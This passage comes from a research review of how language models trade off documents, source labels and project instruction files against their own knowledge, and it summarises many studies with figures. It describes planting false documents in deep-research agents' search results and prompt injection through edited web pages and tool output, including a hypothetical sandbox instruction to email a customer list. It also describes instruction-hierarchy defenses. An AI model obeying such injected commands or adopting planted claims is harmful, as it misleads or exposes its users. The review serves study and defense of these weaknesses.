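All six models are now old, but the comparison between Claude Opus and GPT-4o is still useful because it shows that a model can get better at resisting false documents without rejecting more correct ones. The two models accepted correct documents equally often, but Opus adopted false ones about half as often as GPT-4o.

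Models were less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from the truth. They were also less likely to adopt it if they had been confident in their own first answer, as measured by the probability they assigned to its words. The effect of confidence was modest. Going from no confidence to full confidence lowered the chance of following the document by about 10 to 45 percentage points, depending on the domain.

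This means large errors in familiar quantities are the easiest for an agent to catch. It may catch a manual that gives ten times the usual dose of a common drug, but it will probably miss a slightly wrong parameter name. The payment manual is off by a factor of a hundred, but the error doesn't look large because "dollars" is an ordinary word there.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. They compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the different scales of the two scores, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

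Those figures give equal weight to cases where only the document is right and cases where only the memory is right. Real documentation is usually better than that. In the earlier example, where a manual is wrong 5% of the time and a model's memory 20%, the manual is right in 83% of disagreements. Without the remedy, GPT-4o would answer about 80% of those disagreements correctly, slightly worse than always following the manual, and Claude Opus would reach 85%. The remedy would make GPT-4o reject more correct documents, raising the share of cases in which it picks the wrong source from 14% to about 18%. How sceptical a model should be depends on how reliable its documents are, and a benchmark full of planted errors rewards too much scepticism.

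### Which source the task calls for

In most of these experiments it was obvious that the model should answer from the passage. Sun and colleagues kept the conflicts the same and changed the task. Depending on the task, the model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from memory, or report both views. Another task gave it two conflicting passages and asked it to explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues tested five small open models and GPT-5.2.

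They also varied how plausible the contradictions were. If a model's original answer is that an asteroid's boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

Contradictions between a passage and a model's prior knowledge had little effect on copying from the passage. They did affect answers that were supposed to come only from the passage. On those, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its prior knowledge than when the passage matched it. That knowledge influenced its answers even though the instructions were to ignore it.

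Passages also influenced GPT-5.2 when it was supposed to answer from memory. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. The drop shows that the model failed to ignore a believable passage when told to. It doesn't show that the model got its facts wrong, because Sun and colleagues took their questions from collections in which more than one answer is acceptable, and marked the model's own earlier belief as correct.

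A plausible contradiction was not always more influential than an absurd one. On the task with two passages, all six models scored higher when the opposing passage was absurd, by 1.8 to 13.2 points. A model had to acknowledge both answers to score well, and perhaps two answers are easier to keep apart when one is absurd.

Sun and colleagues lengthened some passages by explaining why the model's belief was wrong, and others by repeating the same text. On questions about the passage, repetition helped at least as much as the explanation. When models still made errors on the tasks that required both views, they also tended to favour the repeated answer. An agent that loads the same manual twice may therefore give it too much weight, even though the second copy adds no evidence, just as a second call to a faulty sandbox adds little.

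Stored knowledge can also distort the scoring of such experiments. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether free-text answers matched a reference answer, and checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one case, the passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. An answer that repeated this advice contained the expected "yes", but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. To avoid such errors, the researchers used multiple-choice questions in their main tests, as Xie and colleagues had done.

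Most work with a manual falls between these tasks. To write code for a payment service, an agent has to rely on the manual for the service's parameters and on its memory for the programming language, and its instructions don't specify when to use which.

### Do three regimes explain the disagreement?

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that the earlier studies seem to disagree only because they tested three different situations. In the first, the model sees a single document, and the document's coherence matters most. In the second, the document competes with the model's own answer, and how well the model knows the fact matters most. In the third, the task determines which source the model should follow.

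Jeripity Venkata tested the account with 450 PopQA questions, each paired with one confident false sentence. In one condition, all five models saw only the sentence and the question. In another, they first answered from memory, then received the sentence in the next turn as a new source that disagreed. A third test used 100 questions and added an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The figures are the shares of answers that followed the false sentence.

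| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Once a model had answered in an earlier turn, it followed the sentence less often on popular subjects than on obscure ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it for 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects but only 71.7% of those about popular ones, and GPT-5.5 showed almost the same drop. But when a single prompt only told Claude or GPT-5.5 what it had said before, the model mostly followed the sentence.

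These results are useful, but they don't establish the three regimes. The first regime depends on coherence, which the experiment never varied. Jeripity Venkata supports it instead with a contrast between Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, but describes that contrast inaccurately. The 47% attributed to Longpre and colleagues as an average over seven models is not among their main results, which vary widely with the training data and the type of question. Another supposed contradiction cites a paper under Augenstein's name, but the reference leads to the study by Xie and colleagues, which is already on the other side of the comparison. The discussion also mistakenly exaggerates the danger of false documents. It reports that GPT-5.5 gave way on 94.6% of well-known facts after committing to an answer, but the results table shows 71.0% for those facts and 94.6% for obscure ones.

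Other experiments also make the first two regimes harder to separate. If the model's confidence mattered mainly when it saw its own earlier answer, confidence should have had little influence in ClashEval, where the model saw one document and no earlier answer. Yet it made a clear difference there. Fouilhé and colleagues also used a single false sentence, and 17 of their 31 models stuck to what they remembered more for countries that people write about often. This effect disappeared in some models, including Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested. In Jeripity Venkata's own data, Llama 4 Maverick followed the single sentence for 94.7% of obscure subjects and 72.0% of popular ones.

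The wording of the question can matter more than any of these factors. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and changed only how the prompt asked for the capital, for example by opening the answer with "Of course". This changed the share of answers Qwen3-14B gave from memory by as much as 95 percentage points, so a figure for how much a model trusts documents means little without the exact prompt.

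Jeripity Venkata's evidence about instructions is stronger. Telling Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini which source to use changed their answers far more than anything else in the study. The two open models followed these instructions less closely. DeepSeek V3 relied on the sentence 100% of the time when told to use the document, and changing the instruction lowered that by only 29 points. Having it give its own answer first lowered its reliance by 43 points, but part of that drop was hedging, since about a quarter of its later answers matched neither its first answer nor the document.

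An agent's earlier messages usually stay in its context, as the model's first answer did in this experiment. An agent that writes "this service takes amounts in cents" before opening the manual may therefore be less likely to believe the manual than one that reads it first. This would help if the agent's memory is right and hurt if the service has since changed.

### What happens inside the model

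Language models contain attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Jin and colleagues (2024) found that some heads mainly bring in information from the context, while others mainly bring in stored knowledge. They called these context heads and memory heads, and proposed switching off or altering the ones that cause a conflict.

Li and colleagues (2025), whose work Fouilhé and colleagues summarize, found that a head that favours the document in one prompt can favour memory in another when the degree of conflict changes slightly. They also found that the effects of changing several heads don't simply add up. Weakening the memory heads may therefore make a model trust its documents more on one set of conflicts but fail to do so on the next, though Li and colleagues did propose a more robust method of intervening.

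Fouilhé and colleagues studied when the choice between the two answers becomes visible using the logit lens, which translates a model's internal state after each layer into the word it would predict if processing stopped there. In every model family they examined, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. The preference may arise in earlier layers, before the logit lens makes it readable.

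Researchers are also unsure where models store knowledge. Many have placed it in the feed-forward networks. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes experiments in which Augenstein's group removed most of the neurons they studied in those networks without changing the models' predictions much. The group suspects that attention holds more of the knowledge than people had assumed. For now, researchers can't reliably tell from a model's internals whether it will follow the document or its stored knowledge on a new prompt.

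### When an interface changes after training

When a software update conflicts with what a model remembers, the model should clearly trust the documentation. If a library has removed a function since the model's training ended, code written from memory will fail, however often the function appeared in the training data. Ashik and colleagues' test of older models included 45 functions that developers had removed or were phasing out, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. The new functions don't involve a real conflict, because a model has no old belief about a function that didn't exist when it was trained.

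The adoption rate is the share of programs that made any attempt to use the updated interface, as judged by a language model. The executable rate is the share of those programs that ran. With only a short note about the change, models adopted it in 74.64% of cases, and the full documentation raised this to 92.87%. The executable rate rose too, but about a third of the adopting programs still failed.

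Modified functions were the hardest, with an adoption rate of 87.14% and an executable rate of 58.19% even with full documentation. A new function name is an obvious cue that something has changed. If the name stays the same and one parameter changes, the old way of calling the function still seems to fit. When models failed to adopt a modified function, their most common error was to call the right function but ignore the change to its parameters.

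The researchers then asked the models to reason before writing and to check their code against the documentation afterwards. This raised the executable rate from 66% to about 74%, with most of the gain coming from the check. The models never ran the code, so they could catch mismatches with the documentation but not errors in it.

Even with these prompts, models didn't adopt the update at all in 195 cases. In 42.1% of them the program left out what the update required, in 16.4% it used the old interface, and in 12.3% it mixed old and new. In one program, GPT-4o mini was supposed to use NumPy's new function "unique_values", but it called the older "unique" and used the new name for a variable. For newly added functions, the model made up an interface in 63% of the failures to adopt.

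Another 781 programs adopted the update and still crashed. Wrong parameters accounted for 26.6% of these crashes and false assumptions about what the function does for another 16%. But 47.9% came from ordinary mistakes unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors. The executable rate therefore exaggerates how much stored knowledge interferes with documentation. It was also measured on models trained no later than 2023, and current coding models make fewer basic errors. The difficulty with small changes to familiar functions is more likely to persist, because it comes from the strength of the old pattern rather than poor programming.

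### When the document is right and the model won't accept it

When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the six models tested in ClashEval kept their answer in only 4.1% to 7.4% of cases. In another 5.6% to 16.6%, they gave an answer that matched neither the document nor their original answer.

The risk may be greatest for facts that change. Augenstein reports a study by her group that compared facts that stay the same, facts that change over time, and facts that people dispute. The researchers gave models a passage that contradicted the stored answer and measured how far it shifted their predictions. Passages shifted predictions most for facts that never change and least for those that change often. This is the reverse of what a user would want, since changing facts are the main reason to give a model a document. The current date would be an extreme case, because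 it changes every day and is always later than the training data.

It isn't settled why this happens. The group found that a model is harder to persuade when it has seen several answers to the same question, although one might expect it to be less certain. Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to each subject's page in Wikidata, an online database of facts, as a measure of how changeable the facts were, and found that it didn't predict how hard a model was to persuade. But most of the questions in that study were about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and an edit to a film's page rarely means that its director has changed.

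Experiments with artificial conflicts probably overstate how often models reject documents in ordinary use. Augenstein's group also collected real web pages that people might consult to check a claim, and found that the pages rarely contradicted a model's knowledge directly. Models also resisted these pages less than artificial passages. An agent reading real documentation will usually accept it, so it is more likely to be misled by an outdated page than to reject a current one.

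## How official appearance changes what a model accepts

The experiments on knowledge conflicts mostly varied what a document claimed and how well the model knew the subject. A real manual also has a company's name on it, and a model may accept a claim because of that name. This is called source deference, and researchers measure it by keeping the claim the same and changing only the source.

### A wrong answer from a "verified source"

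In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers. Each question had three versions. The neutral version contained only the question and the options. The correct-source version added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the right answer. The wrong-source version added the same note with the wrong answer. The researchers counted how many questions each model got right in the neutral version but wrong in the wrong-source version.

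Qwen3.5-27B, for example, correctly answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, but changed its answer to Saturn when the note named Saturn. Seven of the eight models changed between 45% and 88% of their correct answers.

| Model | Wrong without a note | Correct answers changed by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
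| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Gemini almost never gave way, although the scoring program could read only about 77% of its replies.

Some of these changes don't mean that a model gave up something it knew. With two options, a model can be right by luck, and a model that is guessing should take advice. Without the note, OLMo-3.1 did no better than chance. If all of Qwen3.5's errors were bad guesses, about a third of its correct answers were probably lucky. By the same reasoning, luck explains much less for the stronger models, about 9 points of GPT-5.4's 44.7% and 10 of Grok's 87.5%.

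Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the note for the five open models. The weakest version was "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y". A firmer one was "It is strongly suggested that the answer is X, not Y", and the strongest attributed X to "the verified source". In every model, the weakest wording changed the fewest answers and the verified source changed the most. Gemma-4 was wrong about 13% of the time with the weakest note, 21% with the firmer one and 67% with the verified source. The change from the weakest note to the firmer one raises the note's confidence as well as its authority. The change from the firmer note to the verified source is better evidence of the effect of authority because both notes are firm, though the verified-source note also omits the correct answer.

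The position of the claim also matters. In a separate run, Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 84.9% of the time when the attribution came as a note and 41.0% when it came inside a block marked as a retrieved document. GPT-OSS's rate fell from 98.4% to 70.3%. Agents usually encounter such claims in retrieved text, so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

In *GradeTrap*, Dessai (2026) avoided the problem of wording by changing only a heading. Three models saw an image of a question, a student's answer and a card with a different answer. The student's answer was the one the model normally gave. The card's heading was either "Alternative answer" or a label marking it as a peer review, a teacher review or the official answer key. The prompt included an instruction to ignore all of these.

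The models chose the card's answer 5.4% of the time under the plain heading. The teacher heading added 6.9 percentage points and the official key added 19.5, while the peer heading had no reliable effect. With the official key, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 8.1% to 34.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 3.7% to 8.9%. Switching broke the instruction but was not a factual error, because Dessai's questions were trade-offs with two defensible answers. Only the heading could have caused the difference in rates.

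### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Developers already train models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user says. If source deference were the same tendency, that training should reduce it too. Kumar and Chopra compared the two by having a user endorse the same wrong answers with the words "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is".

The source swayed several models far more than the user did. It raised GPT-OSS's wrong-answer rate by 79.3 points, compared with 20.8 for the user. For Grok, the figures were 79.6 and 0.8. The gap was smaller in Qwen3.5, where the user had 85% of the source's effect, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. The comparison isn't quite even, because the user was only "pretty sure" and spoke after the question, while the source's note came before it.

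The researchers then looked for the difference inside the open models. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, or vector, here called h. Kumar and Chopra averaged h over many wrong-source prompts, subtracted the average over the neutral versions, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v that marks the presence of the source's endorsement. They made a user direction in the same way. To remove a direction while the model is working, they replaced h with

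h′ = h − α(h·v)v

The product h·v measures how far h points along v. With α = 1, the formula removes all of h's component along v, and the model continues from the result, h′. The table shows by how many percentage points this raised or lowered the rate at which models followed a wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Following the source | Following the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
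| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the source direction cut source deference by roughly 65 to 80 points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. A developer could therefore stop a model from agreeing with users and barely change its trust in official-looking claims. The separation is incomplete, though, because in OLMo-3.1 removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona had about as much effect on source deference as removing the source direction, so the researchers drew no conclusion from that model.

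The two directions are also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity c between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Removing one of them leaves only √(1 − c²) of the other's length, or 14% to 44%. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and the small remainder represents who it was. They offer this as an interpretation, and their experiments don't isolate the shared part.

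Another test supports the idea that the speaker's identity matters. The prompt introduced the same quoted claim as coming from either "a verified expert source" or "the user". Without changing the text, the researchers shifted the model's internal state at those words from the source toward the user, which closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two speakers in Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1.

Removing a direction fitted to both correct and wrong endorsements lowered the rate at which Qwen3.5 followed a wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2%. But Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the model still accepted correct answers from sources, so it may have stopped using sources altogether.

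### Does the correct answer survive?

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) argue that when a model repeats an authority's mistake, the authority has erased the right answer from the model's internal state, not just changed its output. They gave three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They followed each question with a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought a wrong option was correct.

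The researchers used only questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint. After the physician's hint, accuracy on these was 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect.

The logit lens showed the physician's answer overtaking the correct one in the late layers, at layer 28 in Gemma, for example. Joswin and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the correct option from the model's internal state, on prompts without hints. On the questions where Gemma adopted the physician's answer, the probe's accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% after that layer, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

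This result does not establish that the hint erased the model's knowledge. A probe that scores below chance is still detecting a signal, in this case the hinted letter, which the model was about to give as its answer. Close to the output, any change of answer would produce the same pattern. In one of the paper's examples, the model also kept the relevant medical knowledge but failed to use it. Asked to reason about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma correctly derived a low bicarbonate level both with and without the hint, but with the hint it then chose an option in which bicarbonate is raised.

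The two studies also disagree about whether authority has a general direction in a model's internal state. Joswin and colleagues recorded how the physician's hint changed that state for each question. Adding that change to the same question without a hint moved 63% to 82% of answers to the hinted option. Adding the average change over all questions moved at most 7%, so the researchers conclude that no general "trust more" signal exists. Yet averaged directions worked for Kumar and Chopra in four of five model families. The answer format may explain the difference. The medical hints pointed to different letters, which cancel out in an average, while a trivia question with two options leaves only one other answer once the model abandons its own. The studies also used different models and subject matter, which a direct comparison would have to hold fixed.

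### Rankings of sources, and the effect of repetition

An agent often has to choose between two documents about something its model has never heard of. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 open models and invented people, buildings and organizations. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, with equally plausible values. The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added sources to the tables:

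source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but academic titles had only a weak effect. Such a ranking is a rough guide at best, since people sometimes find an individual more credible than a newspaper. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

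Repetition led models to favor social media accounts over a government agency. When two accounts agreed against the agency and each had its own table, all the models switched to the social media answer, with an average shift of 33.9 points. When both accounts appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the agency's answer stayed ahead. Printing one account's table twice produced a shift of 30.0 points. The models were therefore influenced more by how many times the text appeared than by how many accounts supported it, which is the opposite of what the evidence warrants.

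Source labels can affect a model less than repetition does. In Gemma-3-4B, a government label had an effect of 3.4 points against a social media label, while repetition had an effect of 33.2. Instructions to judge the sources' credibility and disregard repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities with and without the repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government table competed with an unattributed one, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government.

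Models associate real names with learned reputations. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested how vision-language models, which read images as well as text, judge the credibility of news. The outlet's brand had 1.79 times as much influence as the content, and good content could not make up for a brand with low credibility. The models could read the content, and a prompt made them more sensitive to it.

### What research agents put in their reports

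Deep-research agents search the web in many steps and write a long report, so they have more chances to notice that a source is wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents among the search results of two open agent systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. The researchers counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion as their own.

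Without the planted documents, no report reached the false conclusions. With one planted document, 54.7% of reports did. With the usual three, the average rate was 61.0% when the documents were attributed to high-authority institutions, 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low. Format made a larger difference. The rate was 61.0% for documents written as papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Google's Gemini Deep Research was much more sensitive to the institution, with rates of 54% for high authority, 46% for medium and 8% for low.

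These figures don't isolate the effect of the label as Dessai's do. A language model wrote a separate document for every combination of institution and format, so the text changed along with the label. A paper has more room than a post for methods and results, and readers are generally right to trust papers more. Every planted document was false, so the study measures only the harm from that trust.

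Timing mattered more than either cue. Agents adopted the documents' false claims in 40.5% of cases when the documents arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the report was written. Research done after reading the documents seems to give an agent a chance to displace a false claim.

### Good judgement that models don't use

Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search check the documents, and they planted only those that all five classed as misleading. Three of those models later ran the agents that adopted the false conclusions. The researchers don't report how often the five models would reject a true document, but the agents still accepted claims that their own models had rejected when asked to verify them.

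A model may misjudge a source's reliability, or it may judge it correctly and not use that judgment. Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), distinguishes these two failures.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a clear case of the second kind in models that are now old. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopedia Britannica* to fan fiction. The models could correctly say which sources were better. The prompt told them to ignore unreliable documents, such as fan fiction, and reply "I don't know" if no other document had an answer. In those cases, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 still repeated the unreliable document's claim at least 99% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 37% to 71% of the time.

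The same models did much better when a reliable source offered a different answer. In 11 of 12 pairings, o3 was wrong at most 8% of the time. So the models used their ranking to choose between two answers, but they mostly failed when rejecting a source would have left them with no answer. They also had trouble keeping a bad source out of longer texts. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included a grant programme from the story in its summary.

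Models show a similar gap with fabricated statistics. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's retention rate (the share of customers it keeps). The source under study sometimes reported an impossible confidence interval. For a survey of 2,400 customers with a retention rate of 75%, it reported a 95% interval 0.06 points wide. The standard error for that survey is √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400), or about 0.9 points, so the interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

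Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence as

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the figure from the source under study, and c is the average of the other sources. A score of 0 means that the model stayed with the others, and 1 means that it adopted the lone source's figure. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to weigh that source against the rest, it scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Yet when it reviewed the customer claim by itself, it identified the impossible interval every time.

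The prompt for that review helped the models by asking them to look for statistical problems, and they also criticized every valid claim. They also lacked some of the necessary skill. In a marketing scenario with a subtler impossibility, none of the six found the flaw more than 23% of the time. But several models noticed the bad interval while weighing the sources and still used the figure. In the customer scenario, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in 15.4% of its reasoning traces and endorsed the source in 65% of those cases.

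Most of the influence came from a plausible description of the method. When asked which source was most credible, Opus 4.5 chose the source under study 97% of the time if that source described its method without statistics. Adding impossible statistics lowered this to 84%, so Opus discounted them somewhat. The models also gave little weight to technical jargon from the wrong field.

Pradhan and Goley tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for, and concluded that it produced only blanket scepticism. Their figures for GPT-5.4 are more encouraging, since the checklist lowered the influence of impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26 and of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. For Opus 4.5, influence fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. No ordinary user could write such a checklist, because it requires knowing the error in advance.

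A label can also affect a model's ratings without affecting what it does. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a model rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed the answer to the model itself rather than to another assistant. When asked to correct wrong answers, it corrected all of them under both labels.

### Sensitivity to motives

Models look better when the question is whether a source has a reason to mislead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a rational account of advice. It assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend according to

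λ × (listener's benefit) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's benefit)

where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. A listener who knows roughly how much a speaker cares and stands to gain can work out how far to trust the recommendation.

The researchers described 16 speakers by pairing each of four relationships, such as stranger or friend, with each of four payments for the recommendation. Models separately rated each speaker's trustworthiness, the payment and the recommended product. GPT-4o's product ratings correlated at 0.91 with the rational account's predictions from its other ratings. Three reasoning models had lower correlations, from 0.33 to 0.72, although reasoning had helped in the SMeL Test.

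This sensitivity mostly disappeared with real advertising. On 300 sponsored segments from YouTube, with the product names removed, no combination of model and prompt had a correlation above 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. Results were generally better on shorter segments, which suggests that other details distract the models. The models probably also did better on the earlier test because it put all 16 speakers in one conversation, where their payments were easy to compare. The correlations measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with each other, not whether they were right about any product.

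For manuals, the publisher's competence is usually more relevant than its honesty. The company behind a payment service has little reason to lie about whether a field takes dollars or cents, but it may have forgotten to update the page.

### When authority fails or backfires

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested whether pressure can push a model further away from a claim, and found no consistent effect of this kind. They challenged four models on 12 health claims, varying the source from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial. The models barely moved on clearly false claims but yielded on exaggerated or absolute ones. Even when the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source produced larger shifts.

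In that study, the researchers divided each shift in opinion by the product of the authority and evidence levels, each numbered from 1 to 4. Moving one step on the seven-point opinion scale therefore scores 1 for a Reddit user with a pilot study and 1/16 for the World Health Organization with a trial, so a low average can hide real shifts in response to strong sources.

Small reversals appear elsewhere. GPT-5.4's wrong-answer rate fell by 3.1 points when the user in Kumar and Chopra's study claimed to be an expert. In two of Zhu and colleagues' six agent configurations, medium-authority institutions persuaded slightly more often than high-authority ones. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* uses scientific and spiritual testimony to examine how the content of a claim can also reverse a label's effect. Because the effect of an official title varies, an agent's designer can't correct for it by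 subtracting a fixed amount.

### When deferring is right

Deferring to a good source is often correct. GPT-5.4 answered 92.1% of the trivia questions correctly without a note. Suppose the source's errors are independent of the model's, as in the earlier example of a manual and an agent's memory. A source that is right 99% of the time would then be right in about 89% of its disagreements with GPT-5.4, so the model should follow it. A source that is right 80% of the time would be right in only about 26% of them, so the model should keep its own answer.

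The prompts gave no such figure and only called the claim "verified", without saying who had verified it. A model can still use its confidence in the fact itself. OLMo-3.1 correctly answered that humans have 24 ribs without a wrong-source note, but answered 22 with one. A claim that contradicts something so well established should also lower trust in its source.

Most of these experiments score only what happens when the source is wrong, so their results can't separate justified trust from gullibility. ClashEval avoided this problem by also including correct documents. Kumar and Chopra recommend varying the source and the truth of the claim separately, and measuring both how well models use correct evidence and how well they reject false claims.

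When a model repeats an official answer, it is also hard to tell whether the model believes the answer or is only giving the one it thinks is expected. A model may take a note that begins "According to the verified source" as a hint about which answer the user wants, and an official answer key defines what a marker will accept. In either case, the model could repeat the answer without relying on it for anything else. Testing this would require giving the model a task that depends on the fact, such as charging a customer, and seeing which value it uses.

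## When a document arrives as an instruction

Most of the documents discussed so far reached the model as material to read, but a project's instruction file reaches it as instructions. Models learn to rank instructions above tool output, so an agent may follow an outdated file even after reading code that contradicts it.

### Whose instructions count

A model's context mixes text from the company that made the model, the business that deployed it, the user and the tools. Any of this text can contain a command, including text from a web page or file that an attacker has edited. A model that obeyed every command would therefore obey the attacker's too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks of this kind increasingly resemble social engineering.

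Developers use the instruction hierarchy to prevent this. They train the model on conflicting messages of different rank, and it learns to follow the higher-ranked one. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages and then tool returns. Xu and Wu trace the method to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, and report that IH-Challenge, a training dataset released in 2026, strengthens the ranking in current models.

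OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 version, root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the models, instructions from users, and guidelines that context is enough to override. Tool messages, quoted text and attached files have no authority by default.

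To decide which instructions apply, the model first collects every candidate from the Spec and from the system, developer and user messages. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, have been replaced by a later message of the same rank, or appear to be mistaken.

The ranking applies to commands, not facts. If the payment agent's sandbox returned an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the agent should treat the instruction as information and not comply. A receipt for $1.00 contains no command, and its low rank doesn't make it weaker evidence that the amount field is in cents. Code that an agent reads with a tool also keeps its value as evidence despite its low rank.

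A user's request can also give a document authority. According to OpenAI, a user who asks for a new feature implicitly wants the agent to follow the project's AGENTS and README files and any relevant code comments. The agent should follow such instructions when they are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when they could have serious side effects. In other unclear cases, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. An AGENTS.md file in the working folder deserves more trust than a stray downloaded text file, and a random web page deserves none.

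Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), mostly describes factors for the model to weigh instead of fixed rules. Anthropic names three "principals" that Claude should help: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. Documents and tools are not principals, though Anthropic may give Claude supplementary guidelines on matters such as tool integrations.

### How an old line outranks the code

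Suppose a team's programs once reported their progress with print, a basic command that writes text to the screen, and someone wrote "Use print() for progress messages" in CLAUDE.md. The team later moved every module to logging, a more elaborate system for recording messages, but left the line in CLAUDE.md. Someone now asks an agent to add a feature.

Claude Code delivers the file in a user message, with a notice that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, inside a tag labelled INSTRUCTIONS. The file therefore has the priority of a user message from the start. When the agent then opens a module and finds logging throughout, that code arrives as a tool result. In Xu and Wu's account, the line about print keeps the priority of an instruction after it has stopped being true, while the current code has the lower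 priority of tool output.

OpenAI's rules don't require this outcome, because they let a model set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken. A line that every module contradicts is a reasonable candidate, but agents rarely set it aside.

### Forty projects with a stale file

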